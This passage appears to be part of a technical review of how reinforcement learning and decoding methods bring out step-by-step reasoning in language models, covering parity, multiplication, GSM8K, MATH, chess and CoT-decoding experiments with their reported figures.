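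Rewarding correct answers favours long traces more strongly in multiplication than in parity. Half of all parity guesses are rewarded, but almost no multiplication guesses are, so practically every rewarded answer is a long trace. But many groups contain no correct answer and therefore have no effect on training. A model that has learned the traces produces at least one correct answer in 68% of groups of four at p = 0.25, and in 34% at p = 0.1.

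In the runs where sampled accuracy had already jumped to p, the model could multiply before reinforcement learning began. Greedy accuracy alone would make it look as if reinforcement learning had taught the model to multiply, and Tsilivis and colleagues describe the capability as appearing almost absent during pre-training.

### When the model has not learned the traces

The hardest setting combined 7-digit numbers with p = 0.1. None of the three runs learned the long traces, even with up to 38 hours of GPU training, and reinforcement learning then failed too. The training data contained only about 80,800 long traces, each with more than 160 tokens. The cause could be too few different traces or too little training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

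Greedy accuracy is close to 0% in this setting, as it is with 5 digits and p = 0.25, so only sampling distinguishes the two cases.

A software problem also made models look worse than they were. The library used for GRPO left dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, switched on while the models generated answers. With dropout on, the models gave no correct answers, even in the first round of reinforcement learning. Long traces are very sensitive to such disturbances. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 59-token answer is entirely correct only 55% of the time, and a 167-token answer only 19% of the time.

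The other problem affected some early checkpoints at p = 0.5. After reinforcement learning, these models gave correct products but had not learned to stop, so they wrote until they reached the length limit. The reward program accepted such answers but the test program didn't, so these runs count as failures in the results.

### Fine-tuning Llama on GSM8K

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems with written solutions, about 7,500 of them for training. Tsilivis and colleagues used half of the training problems to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and the other half for GRPO. Fine-tuning is further next-token training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They used the base version of the model, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions.

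In the prompt's format, the reasoning goes between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The short format leaves the reasoning part empty. For this data, the paper describes $p_{\text{cot}}$ as the probability of dropping the reasoning, the reverse of its definition elsewhere. But the paper treats $p_{\text{cot}} = 1$ as the case with full reasoning, so the results fit the usual definition. As before, p is the share of training answers that keep their steps.

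The threshold formula suggests that greedy decoding would need p to be above one half here, because every short answer continues with the same closing marker after the opening marker, while the worked solutions begin with many different words. The experiment can't test this, because each score averages four answers per question, sampled at temperature 1. Sampled accuracy should rise gradually with p, without a threshold. The GSM8K results do show whether a small share of worked solutions limits sampled accuracy and whether reinforcement learning removes the limit.

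In the main experiment, p was 0.05, so fewer than 200 of the roughly 3,700 fine-tuning answers included their steps. Early in fine-tuning, accuracy was low and the answers were much shorter than those of a model fine-tuned on full solutions. Both increased with further fine-tuning, but accuracy levelled off below that of the full-solution model. GRPO then quickly raised accuracy to that model's level, even when it started after one pass through the fine-tuning data.

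Length calibration alone doesn't explain why answers grew longer during fine-tuning, because worked solutions make up the same 5% of the data in every pass. The paper reports average lengths but not the share of long answers, so it is unclear whether this model was calibrated.

### With almost no worked solutions

Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned models with p = 0.01 and with no worked solutions. GRPO used groups of 32 answers in these experiments. The table shows how often a calibrated model would produce at least one long trace in a group of that size, alongside the reported outcome.

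| p | Worked solutions in fine-tuning | Groups with at least one long trace | Outcome of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | only two checkpoints succeeded, without longer answers |
| 0.01 | about 37 | 28% | longer and better answers from almost all checkpoints |
| 0.05 | about 190 | 81% | reliable success, with longer answers |

At p = 0.01, the exceptions were the checkpoints after 1 and 10 passes. Their answers didn't grow longer, and their accuracy levelled off well below that of the others. This fits the explanation from parity, in which reinforcement learning can make long traces more common only if some already appear among the samples. When long traces are this rare, whether training samples them in time may depend on chance.

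The two successes at p = 0 don't fit that explanation, because accuracy rose without the responses getting longer. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute them to something the model had learned in pre-training.

### How the answers changed during training

The paper includes sampled answers from one GSM8K run, which started after a single pass at p = 0.05. The questions differ between stages, so the examples illustrate the change but don't measure it.

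At the first step of reinforcement learning, the question was how old a girl named Harriet is, and the correct answer was 13. Of the 32 sampled answers, 31 were wrong. Eight of them copied the placeholder phrase "reasoning process here" from the prompt into the reasoning part, and others put dots or a date there. The only correct answer came after the words "could not solve the problem", so it was almost certainly a lucky guess. One answer attempted a longer calculation, but it was wrong and ignored the required format.

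By step 58, the answers were a mixture of dots, fragments and real attempts. The question was how many of 120 exams a teacher still has to grade after grading 60% on Monday and 75% of the rest on Tuesday. In one answer, the model correctly calculated that she grades 72 exams on Monday and 36 on Tuesday, but gave 36 as the result instead of the remaining 12. That answer earned only the formatting points. In another, the reasoning was wrong throughout, but the result was 12 and the answer earned the full reward. Rewarding only the result can reinforce bad reasoning, as Zelikman and colleagues found with STaR.

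After almost 120 steps, most answers were long and correct. In these answers to a question about a boy reading a 360-page book, the model added up the pages for each day and subtracted the total, much like the worked solutions in GSM8K. Tsilivis and colleagues interpret this phase as the model making more use of the few worked solutions it saw in fine-tuning.

The reference solutions contain calculator notes in double angle brackets, which repeat each piece of arithmetic, but none of the model's printed answers include them. This suggests that the model did not learn only from the fine-tuning solutions. A single pass through the fine-tuning data is also only about 15 parameter updates, far too few to teach a model arithmetic and how to read word problems, so most of the ability to solve these problems must have come from pre-training.

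After 4,676 steps, the answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. The examples printed in the paper all begin by listing the facts in the question under the same introductory phrase, and they are much wordier than the reference solutions. By then, accuracy had risen above that of the model fine-tuned on full solutions, and the answers had grown even longer. Tsilivis and colleagues think the early, rapid gains came from the fine-tuning data and the later ones from pre-training. The parity and multiplication models had no such later phase because they had not been trained on any other text.

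### Competition problems

MATH is a collection of harder, high-school-level problems. For these experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues used the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained further to follow instructions. The design was otherwise similar, with 20 passes of fine-tuning on one half of the data and 300 steps of GRPO on the other half.

Fine-tuning with a small p again gave worse results than fine-tuning on full solutions. During reinforcement learning, models with a smaller p improved the most relative to where they started, and their answers became longer. Some runs eventually collapsed, which the researchers attribute to too high a learning rate. The published curves stop before the collapse.

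The change of format is clearest in the printed answers from the 3B model with p = 0.01. At the start, nearly all its answers were short and wrong. At step 87, it wrote short calculations in the part reserved for the answer, usually with a wrong result. One of these, "20 + 8" for a problem whose solution is 20, earned partial credit because it contained the right number.

At step 92, most answers to a logarithm problem were just the number 1, which is wrong, but one answer worked through the problem and correctly arrived at 2. Ten steps later, the model was writing out derivations for a geometry problem, several of them correct and similar in style to the fine-tuning solutions. The parity explanation predicts this pattern, in which long answers are rare at first, earn a high reward and soon become common.

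The 8B model with p = 0.01 also gave longer answers as training went on, but by step 181 they no longer followed the format from fine-tuning, so the model was probably returning to a way of answering it had learned earlier. Tsilivis and colleagues believe Meta had trained both models heavily on MATH before releasing them.

The 8B model's wrong guesses can also agree with each other. At the first step, 11 of the 20 printed answers to a geometry problem were 103, so a majority vote would have chosen that number instead of the correct answer, 61. Wrong guesses in multiplication would probably be spread over many different products, but a model with some knowledge of a subject may make one particular mistake more often than others.

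### The influence of earlier training

In the multiplication experiments, p describes all of the model's training data, but in the Llama experiments it describes only the fine-tuning data, a tiny part of the total. A model fine-tuned with p = 0.01 may already have been trained on many thousands of worked solutions, and nobody outside Meta can say how many or in what form.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Researchers mostly study reinforcement learning separately from pre-training, and pre-training data are so large and uncontrolled that it is hard to tell which stage produced a given behaviour.

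Pre-training also affects how well reinforcement learning works. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of pre-training. Reinforcement learning was effective from very early checkpoints, and often worked as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On harder problems, the choice of pre-training data mattered more than model size. Two models fine-tuned on the same 5% of worked solutions could therefore respond quite differently to GRPO if their pre-training data differed.

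## Models pre-trained on known mixtures of mathematical text

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about the Llama models' earlier training by pre-training their own models on public data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echo Chamber* with models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Their data looked much more like real text than parity does. They also knew exactly what it contained, so they could compare the formats in a model's output with those in its training data.

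### Three formats, all with worked solutions

Nearly all their mixtures contained two large collections of mathematical documents and up to three sets of problems, with solutions that other language models had written.

| Dataset | Problem-solution pairs | Form of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | a Python function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags, then the result |
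| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | ordinary language, with the result in a box |

The function name and the tags make the two code formats easy to find in a model's output. Zhao and colleagues counted everything else as natural language.

In one TinyGSM problem, a man has $18 and needs $9 more to buy some oranges at $0.75 each. The solution adds the two amounts in one line of code and divides the total by the price per orange in another. It doesn't state the answer, 36, because the evaluation program runs the code to get it, whereas a solution in ordinary language has to include the arithmetic.

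All three formats therefore include intermediate steps, unlike the short answers in the parity data, so long traces make up 100% of these datasets. The experiments test which of these formats a model uses, and can't show whether it would reason step by step or answer directly.

### Output shares and data shares

Zhao and colleagues pre-trained two of the smaller models on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 for one model and eight for the other. They tested both on GSM8K questions before any reinforcement learning. The expected share in the table is calculated from the number of pairs in the two datasets.

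| Passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 pairs | TinyGSM pairs | Expected OpenMathInstruct1 share | Actual share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.2 million | 12.3 million | 37% | 62% |
| 8 | 14.4 million | 12.3 million | 54% | similar |

The first model wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, almost the reverse of their shares in the data. Doubling the number of passes barely changed the output. If the odds had grown in proportion to the data, the OpenMathInstruct1 share would have risen to about 77%, and the TinyGSM share would have fallen to 17%.

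Calibration applies to each context separately, while the counts describe the data as a whole, so this may not be a failure of calibration. Each dataset has its own questions, so the questions here, unlike the parity inputs, help indicate the format of the answer. GSM8K's test questions may look more like the questions in OpenMathInstruct1.

The last four passes also repeat the 1.8 million answers from the first four instead of adding new ones. This repetition may mostly strengthen the model's memory of which format belongs to those particular questions, without much changing its predictions for unfamiliar ones. Zhao and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

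Decoding doesn't explain the reversal. The evaluation used greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.7, so it did not directly measure calibration at temperature 1. But a lower temperature normally favours the more common format. If one fixed opening token determined the format, a format with a 37% share would fall to about 32% at temperature 0.7 and to zero under greedy decoding.

These results show that counting formats in a corpus is a poor way to predict a model's output, though they don't refute calibration. Counting long traces and short answers in web text must be a poor way to predict it too.

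### Which format reinforcement learning selects

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They mainly used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. In nearly every run, the model came to use one format almost exclusively, usually within the first pass through the questions, and accuracy rose most during the same period.

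The model with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 switched to TinyGSM, the rarer but more accurate format. The model with eight passes switched to OpenMathInstruct1, although TinyGSM was again more accurate at the start. Its overall accuracy fell during the switch, ended up below that of the first model and declined further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode. Training with GRPO produced the same two switches.

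Geodesic's toy model, in which a common option gains faster than a rare one with the same reward, suggests how two such similar starting points could lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose 62% of answers use the OpenMathInstruct1 format, 28% use the TinyGSM format, and the remaining 10% are always wrong. TinyGSM then gains on OpenMathInstruct1 from the start only if its accuracy is at least 9% higher in relative terms, such as 33% against 30%. With a smaller advantage, TinyGSM falls further behind at first. Extra passes over OpenMathInstruct1 probably made answers in that format more accurate, which could have been enough to reverse the outcome.

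The toy model doesn't explain why the worse format remained dominant, because in that model the best option eventually becomes dominant. A real training run draws only a few samples per question (eight in these experiments), so a format that has become rare enough hardly appears among them.

Expert Iteration, which like STaR retrains the model on its own correct answers, changed the shares only slightly. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because they restarted from the original model in every round. The filtering calculation for parity suggests that the kinds of worked solution may also have been too similar in accuracy. If two kinds are right 33% and 30% of the time, each round multiplies the ratio of the more accurate kind to the other by only 1.1, compared with 2 for parity.

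Towards the end of the run with all three datasets, the takeover also slightly reduced the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 64 samples, even though single answers had become more accurate. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some natural-language answers and prevented this decline, while accuracy on single answers was similar.

### Larger models choose differently

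On the mixture of all three datasets, the 150-million-parameter model settled on the TinyGSM format and the 1-billion-parameter model on natural language. In the larger model, natural language was at first the least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM, so neither the starting shares nor the starting accuracies would have predicted the result.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater capacity to answer correctly in natural language. The evaluation is consistent with this explanation because Python runs the TinyGSM code, so a model that writes such code never has to do arithmetic. This helps a small model most. A larger model needs that help less, and its natural-language answers may have had more room to improve during training. The toy model doesn't include this improvement because its rewards are fixed.

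The choice of datasets also strongly affected results on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before and after reinforcement learning on the easier GSM8K questions.

| Question-and-answer data in pre-training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
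| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 raised the starting score by far more than reinforcement learning did in any row. The table doesn't show which feature of that dataset was responsible. Compared with OpenMathInstruct1, it has more problems, its solutions are in natural language, and they came from a much stronger model.

### Choosing a strategy for each problem

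GSM8K questions are similar enough that one format can be the best choice for nearly all of them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied a task on which no single strategy works in every case. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a published model with 1.5 billion parameters, so they controlled the fine-tuning data but not the pre-training data.

The problems use arithmetic that wraps around at 11, with a random symbol for each number, so the model can't rely much on ordinary arithmetic it learned earlier. Evaluation problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. The worked solutions either go forward through the operations or go backward and undo them. Either strategy can solve both kinds of problem, but going forward is easier for evaluation and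 going backward is easier for inversion.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,048 solutions to problems with 2 to 5 operations. The solutions were all forward, all backward, or a random choice between the two for each problem. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems with 6 to 9 operations. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems.

| Fine-tuning solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After | Evaluation problems, after | Inversion problems, after |
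|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Mixed | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

During reinforcement learning, the mixed model learned to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. The other two models became almost perfect at the kind of problem that suited their strategy, but they made no progress on the other kind because neither learned the strategy it lacked.

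Before reinforcement learning, the mixed model behaved roughly as calibration predicts. On evaluation problems, the forward model was right 97.1% of the time and the backward model 11.9%. A model that had both skills and chose between them with equal probability would score about 54.5%, and the mixed model scored 64.3%. On inversion problems, the same calculation gives 24.8%, and the mixed model scored 27.1%. These results match the data shares much more closely than those in *Echo Chamber* do, probably because the choice of solution in the fine-tuning data was independent of the question, as it is in the parity data.

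The model learned which strategy to use within about 40 training steps, and kept improving after that by making fewer mistakes in carrying it out. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues limited reinforcement learning to short problems, the mixed model's score on longer ones rose from 47% to just 60%. They attribute that gain to better strategy selection alone.

### The amount and content of pre-training data

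Shen and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training data, using chess because a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, which contain moves but no written reasoning. They then fine-tuned the models on traces that list several possible continuations before the chosen move, and used reinforcement learning to reward complete solutions to chess puzzles.

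Models that had learned to predict human games better also solved puzzles better after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between pre-training loss and the final score was −0.93 with little reinforcement learning and −0.99 with a lot. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the number of training tokens. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

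Their chess experiments also compare direct answers with written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on the winning moves alone made the first attempt more accurate at every model size. However, larger models solved more puzzles within 16 attempts, especially hard ones, when fine-tuned with reasoning traces, and a test of single answers would miss much of that benefit.

Strengthening a model's existing preferences is only part of the effect of reinforcement learning. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also increased the probability of some wrong moves the model already preferred.

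Bansal and colleagues also changed the content of the data. Their main model had 1 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them high-quality mathematics. Reinforcement learning on a checkpoint from only 4 billion tokens into pre-training raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. This comparison probably understates the gain, because the original checkpoint was tested with eight worked examples in its prompt and the reinforcement-trained one with none.

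The 18% comes from successful runs. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs with other random seeds failed to improve on the test. In one pair of runs, the training reward was nearly identical although only one run learned to solve new problems, so the other's failure was not visible in the reward curve.

Early reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems. To improve it, Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, and separately trained a model of the original size on an extra 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics. The larger model started from a higher score but didn't gain more from reinforcement learning. The extra data increased the gain substantially. It also increased total training by a fifth, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of content from that of quantity. However, a fifth more text of the original kind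 would be unlikely to have such a large effect.

### About 1% exposure can be enough

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems with step-by-step solutions. The same calculation could appear in a story about animals in a zoo or about teachers in schools. They measured how much pre-training data a model needs from a particular setting before reinforcement learning can succeed in that setting.

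The models had 100 million parameters and were pre-trained on 10 billion tokens. Most of the data was zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data and had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths.

The models learned to solve the longer school problems, even those with 20 operations, when school problems made up 1% of the pre-training data, but not when they made up 0% or 0.1%. The score was the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 128 samples, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right. When the models had seen enough school problems in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised this score by up to 60 percentage points.

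The 1% figure is specific to this experiment's design. Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, so the minimum could lie anywhere in that range. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school problems in pre-training covered all lengths from 2 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning then substantially improved performance on school problems, even when it used only zoo problems. So the content of the rare examples mattered as well as their number.

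The post-training data mattered too. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pre-training data, models showed little transfer if school problems were 1% or less of the reinforcement learning data. When school problems were about 10% of the reinforcement learning data, the score on them rose by more than 76 points.

More exposure to harder problems in pre-training doesn't always increase the gain from reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems, the gain on the longest problems peaked at over 22 points with a share of 20%. With a larger share, the model already solved more of the longest problems before reinforcement learning began.

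### Why minimum exposure is not the greedy threshold

The 1% in this experiment is the proportion of school problems in the whole corpus, whereas the one-third threshold in parity applies to the mixture weight p, the proportion of long traces among answers to the same kind of question. Every school problem came with a worked solution, so p was 100% for these problems even when they made up only 1% of the corpus. The training data contained no short answers to them that could have led greedy decoding to skip the steps.

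The model needs a minimum exposure to a setting to learn its vocabulary and basic operations, so that some of its samples are right and reinforcement learning can reward them. This minimum probably depends more on the number of examples than on their percentage. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, and a corpus ten times as large would contain the same number at 0.1%. The greedy threshold depends on which next token is most probable, so once the model has learned both formats as well as it can, ten times as much data in the same proportions does not change it.

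*Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's first attempt from its coverage, the total probability it gives to good answers. Success within many samples is a convenient but imperfect measure of coverage. A model that gives correct answers a probability of only 1% has a 72% chance of producing at least one in 128 samples, even though its greedy answer may be wrong. A mathematical analysis, *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, likewise finds that diverse, balanced pre-training data can build abilities that become visible only after post-training.

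A model can therefore be far above the minimum exposure and still below the greedy threshold. For example, longer pre-training made reinforcement learning succeed more often on Tsilivis and colleagues' 50-bit parity models with p = 0.05, but the models' greedy answers stayed short.

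## Reasoning hidden behind the first token of a web-trained model

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) reported signs of the same hidden skill in large web-trained models a year before the parity study. Wang and Zhou asked the models questions without instructing them to reason. Under greedy decoding, the models usually gave a short answer, often a wrong one. When Wang and Zhou replaced the first token with a less probable one and let greedy decoding continue from there, the models often wrote out worked solutions.

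### How CoT-decoding works

Their main model was Google's PaLM-2 in its pre-trained form, before any training to follow instructions. The prompt was just the question, with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it, because a pre-trained model without these labels tends to continue the question. Their method, CoT-decoding (CoT stands for chain of thought), works as follows:

1. The model computes the probabilities of all possible first tokens, and the program keeps the ten most probable.
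2. The program starts one answer with each of the ten and completes it greedily. The answer that starts with the top token is the ordinary greedy answer.
3. For each answer, the program finds the final result and computes a confidence score for it.
4. The program returns the result with the highest score. In a second version, it first adds up the scores of all answers that give the same result.

The score compares the two most probable tokens at each position of the final result. If the result has n tokens, and the two highest probabilities at position t are $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$, the score is

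$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}\right).$$

It is close to 1 if one result has nearly all the probability by the time the model writes it, and close to 0 if another result is almost as probable.

In one example, someone has 3 apples, their father has 2 more than they do, and the question is how many they have together. The table shows some answers from Mistral 7B, also in its pre-trained form.

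| Rank of first token | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 5 | 0.23 |
| 2 | repeats the question | 0.72 |
| 3 | a sentence giving 5 as the total | 0.32 |
| 4 | father has 5, so 8 together | 0.96 |
| 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 for the father, then 3 + 5 = 8 | 0.93 |

The program discards answers that end in a question mark, which removes the second one. Of the rest, the two that show steps score by far the highest, and both are correct.

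Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that the highest-scoring answer contained reasoning steps 88% of the time. On these questions, PaLM-2 Large was right 44% of the time under greedy decoding and 72% with CoT-decoding. Choosing the most probable of the ten complete answers gave 37%, as expected from a rule that penalises length. Dividing each answer's log probability by its length raised this to 51%.

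### Accuracy by model and task

The table compares greedy decoding with CoT-decoding. MultiArith consists of multi-step arithmetic word problems. In the year-parity task, the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year, which is easy once it has written down the year.

| Model | Task | Greedy | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Large, pre-trained | GSM8K | 34.8% | 63.2% |
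| PaLM-2 Large, pre-trained | Year parity | 57.0% | 95.0% |
| Mistral 7B, pre-trained | GSM8K | 9.9% | 25.1% |
| Mistral 7B, pre-trained | MultiArith | 14.3% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B, pre-trained | Year parity | 35.0% | 66.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | MultiArith | 37.8% | 66.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Year parity | 62.2% | 73.5% |

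Larger PaLM-2 models were no better at year parity than smaller ones under greedy decoding. With CoT-decoding, accuracy rose with size until it was almost perfect. Someone who tested only greedy decoding would conclude that scale doesn't help on this task.

Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests and responses, including many worked solutions. It more than tripled Mistral's greedy accuracy on GSM8K and halved the further gain from CoT-decoding. For PaLM-2, Wang and Zhou found that considering more first tokens helped the tuned models less, which suggests that tuning had moved worked solutions into the top few ranks, as a higher share of them in the training data should. But Mistral's gain from CoT-decoding on MultiArith hardly shrank, from 31.4 points to 28.7, and the tuned model still sometimes tried to answer directly.

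Telling PaLM-2 Large to think step by step raised its accuracy on GSM8K to 75.1%, more than CoT-decoding did. The same instruction raised Mistral's accuracy to only 17.5%. Combining the instruction with CoT-decoding raised accuracy to 87.0% for PaLM-2 Large and 48.4% for Mistral. The instruction acts as a strong hint about the format of the answer.

### Common and rare tasks

Wang and Zhou also tested PaLM-2 Large on artificial tasks of increasing difficulty. In one, a parity problem put into words, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the task is to determine whether it is still heads up. In another, Web of Lies, the task is to work out from a chain of statements whether someone is telling the truth.

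| Task | Greedy | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, 2 people | 70% | 94% |
| Coin flip, 3 people | 53% | 57% |
| Coin flip, 4 people | 48% | 55% |
| Web of Lies, 3 statements | 76% | 87% |
| Web of Lies, 5 statements | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Arithmetic, easiest level | 39% | 56% |
| Arithmetic, hardest level | 0% | 16% |

On coin-flip questions with three or four people, the gains are too small to distinguish from chance, since each level had only 100 questions. The model wrote out the steps but lost track of the coin, and CoT-decoding can only recover a procedure that the model carries out reliably. By contrast, the parity models of Tsilivis and colleagues could work through 50 bits step by step almost without error, but they never wrote out those steps under greedy decoding.

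Wang and Zhou report that correct traces were usually available when a problem needed one or two steps, but hard to find when it needed three or more. They link this to a task's prominence in the pre-training data, and suggest that models answer directly because most questions in those data were simple. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment varied difficulty without measuring how often each task occurs in the data, so rare tasks and long tasks could look the same in the results. The arithmetic scores also fit the pattern less well, because the gain from CoT-decoding was about as large at the hardest level (16 points) as at the easiest (17).

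### Comparison with the parity models

In both cases a correct long trace has some probability, but greedy decoding doesn't produce it. The 2024 study can't locate a threshold, though, because p is unknown for PaLM-2's training data.

We can't infer much about the total share of long traces from the rank of a token that starts one. In one GSM8K example, the correct worked solution started with the tenth most probable token. That token's probability is at most 10%, but it could be 5% or 0.01%. Other long traces may start with other tokens, so the total share of long traces could be higher than 10%.

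The sampling results suggest a low share of worked-out reasoning. PaLM-2 Large scored 40.6% on GSM8K with a majority vote over ten sampled answers, not much above its greedy score. Wang and Zhou attribute this to the model's strong tendency to start with a direct answer. If 5% of samples were long reasoning traces, ten samples would have only a 40% chance of including one, and a single correct answer would be outvoted if the short answers shared the same mistake. CoT-decoding tries each of the ten most likely first tokens once, even the improbable ones, so its accuracy doesn't measure how often the model would produce such reasoning when sampled.

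Greedy output in real models also varies from question to question. On a GSM8K problem about selling duck eggs, PaLM-2's greedy answer included the reasoning steps and was correct. Unlike that of a parity prompt, the wording of a real question can favour one answer format.

CoT-decoding would fail on the parity models. At p = 0.25, both possible first tokens lead to a short answer under greedy decoding, because the short and long formats don't differ until the second token. To get a long trace, a program would have to copy the first bit and then force the model to continue. In the multiplication data, the formats differ at the first token, so the second most probable opening should lead straight to a long trace. Wang and Zhou also note that the best place to branch depends on the task. Once Mistral has started its apple answer with "5", branching later rarely leads to a correct answer, but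 on year parity, branching in the middle of an answer can still lead to a correct trace.

### GCoT-decoding

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to questions without a fixed form of answer in *GCoT-Decoding*. They observed that the most probable first tokens often lead to near-copies of the same mistake. When asked what three historical wars have in common, a model gave answers about diplomacy or treaties when it started from the first tokens ranked 1, 2, 3 and 5, and gave the right category only from the token ranked 8.

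Their program therefore spreads its ten attempts over the Fibonacci ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on up to 89. It also looks for the first point where the probability of the chosen token falls below 0.2, goes back one token and tries two alternatives there. Finally, it groups answers that mean the same thing and adds up the scores within each group.

| Model | Task | Greedy | CoT-decoding | GCoT-decoding |
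|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 10.5% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 7B | GSM8K | 11.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.9% | 36.3% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 7B | MultiArith | 18.7% | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiArith | 38.8% | 72.3% | 74.3% |

These results confirm the original finding on a newer model, since both methods roughly double the greedy accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The older method still does better on the two older models, perhaps partly because the Fibonacci sequence leaves gaps between ranks. In the apple example, it would skip ranks 4 and 9, which held both of the correct solutions shown.

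GCoT-decoding usually did best on open-ended questions, but that isn't always evidence of hidden reasoning. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it raised the share of Gemma's responses containing the reference answer from 42.8% under greedy decoding to 54.6%. That improvement came from pooling answers across paths, since the share was only 41.9% when Luo and colleagues took the single highest-scoring path instead.

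Another comparison also suggests that the opening matters most. With ten attempts per GSM8K question, Gemma scored 21.8% when only the first token was varied (apart from occasional backtracking), and between 7.9% and 9.4% when every token was sampled.

### Training only the opening

If the opening of a solution matters this much, reinforcement learning may work largely by changing it. *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training only the first 32 tokens of a solution. Some of the same researchers had also worked on the parity study or on *Echo Chamber*, which found that reinforcement learning tends to converge on one answer format.

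In the main method, Prefix-RL, a small model with about 1 billion parameters reads the question and writes the opening of the solution. A much larger model with fixed parameters writes the rest. The small model is trained with PPO, using a reward for correct final answers. A simpler method groups openings that the large model already produces and puts the most successful one before every solution.

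| Large model | Test | Alone | With Prefix-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | 67.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 7B | AMC 23 | 40.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 70B, compressed | MATH-500 | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 70B, compressed | AIME | 32.8% | 49.1% |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two. Rocha Filho and colleagues estimate that their method needs about 3,000 times less training computation than standard reinforcement learning, and they say it captures "a large fraction" of the gains. In their abstract, they more cautiously attribute "at least some of the gains" to favouring a better solution strategy. These scores compare the method with the unmodified model, not with full reinforcement learning, so they don't show how large the fraction is. Thirty-two tokens are enough for a sentence about the problem, so the small model may contribute some content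 as well as a format.

### Two tokens compared with full reinforcement learning

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, make the missing comparison, using openings too short to carry any content. For Olmo-3-7B, a model with public training data, the opening was a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay". To choose it, they sampled answers after 20 common openings and kept the opening whose answers agreed most with one another, without using the correct answers.

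| Test | No fixed opening | Two fixed tokens | Reinforcement learning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | all |
| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
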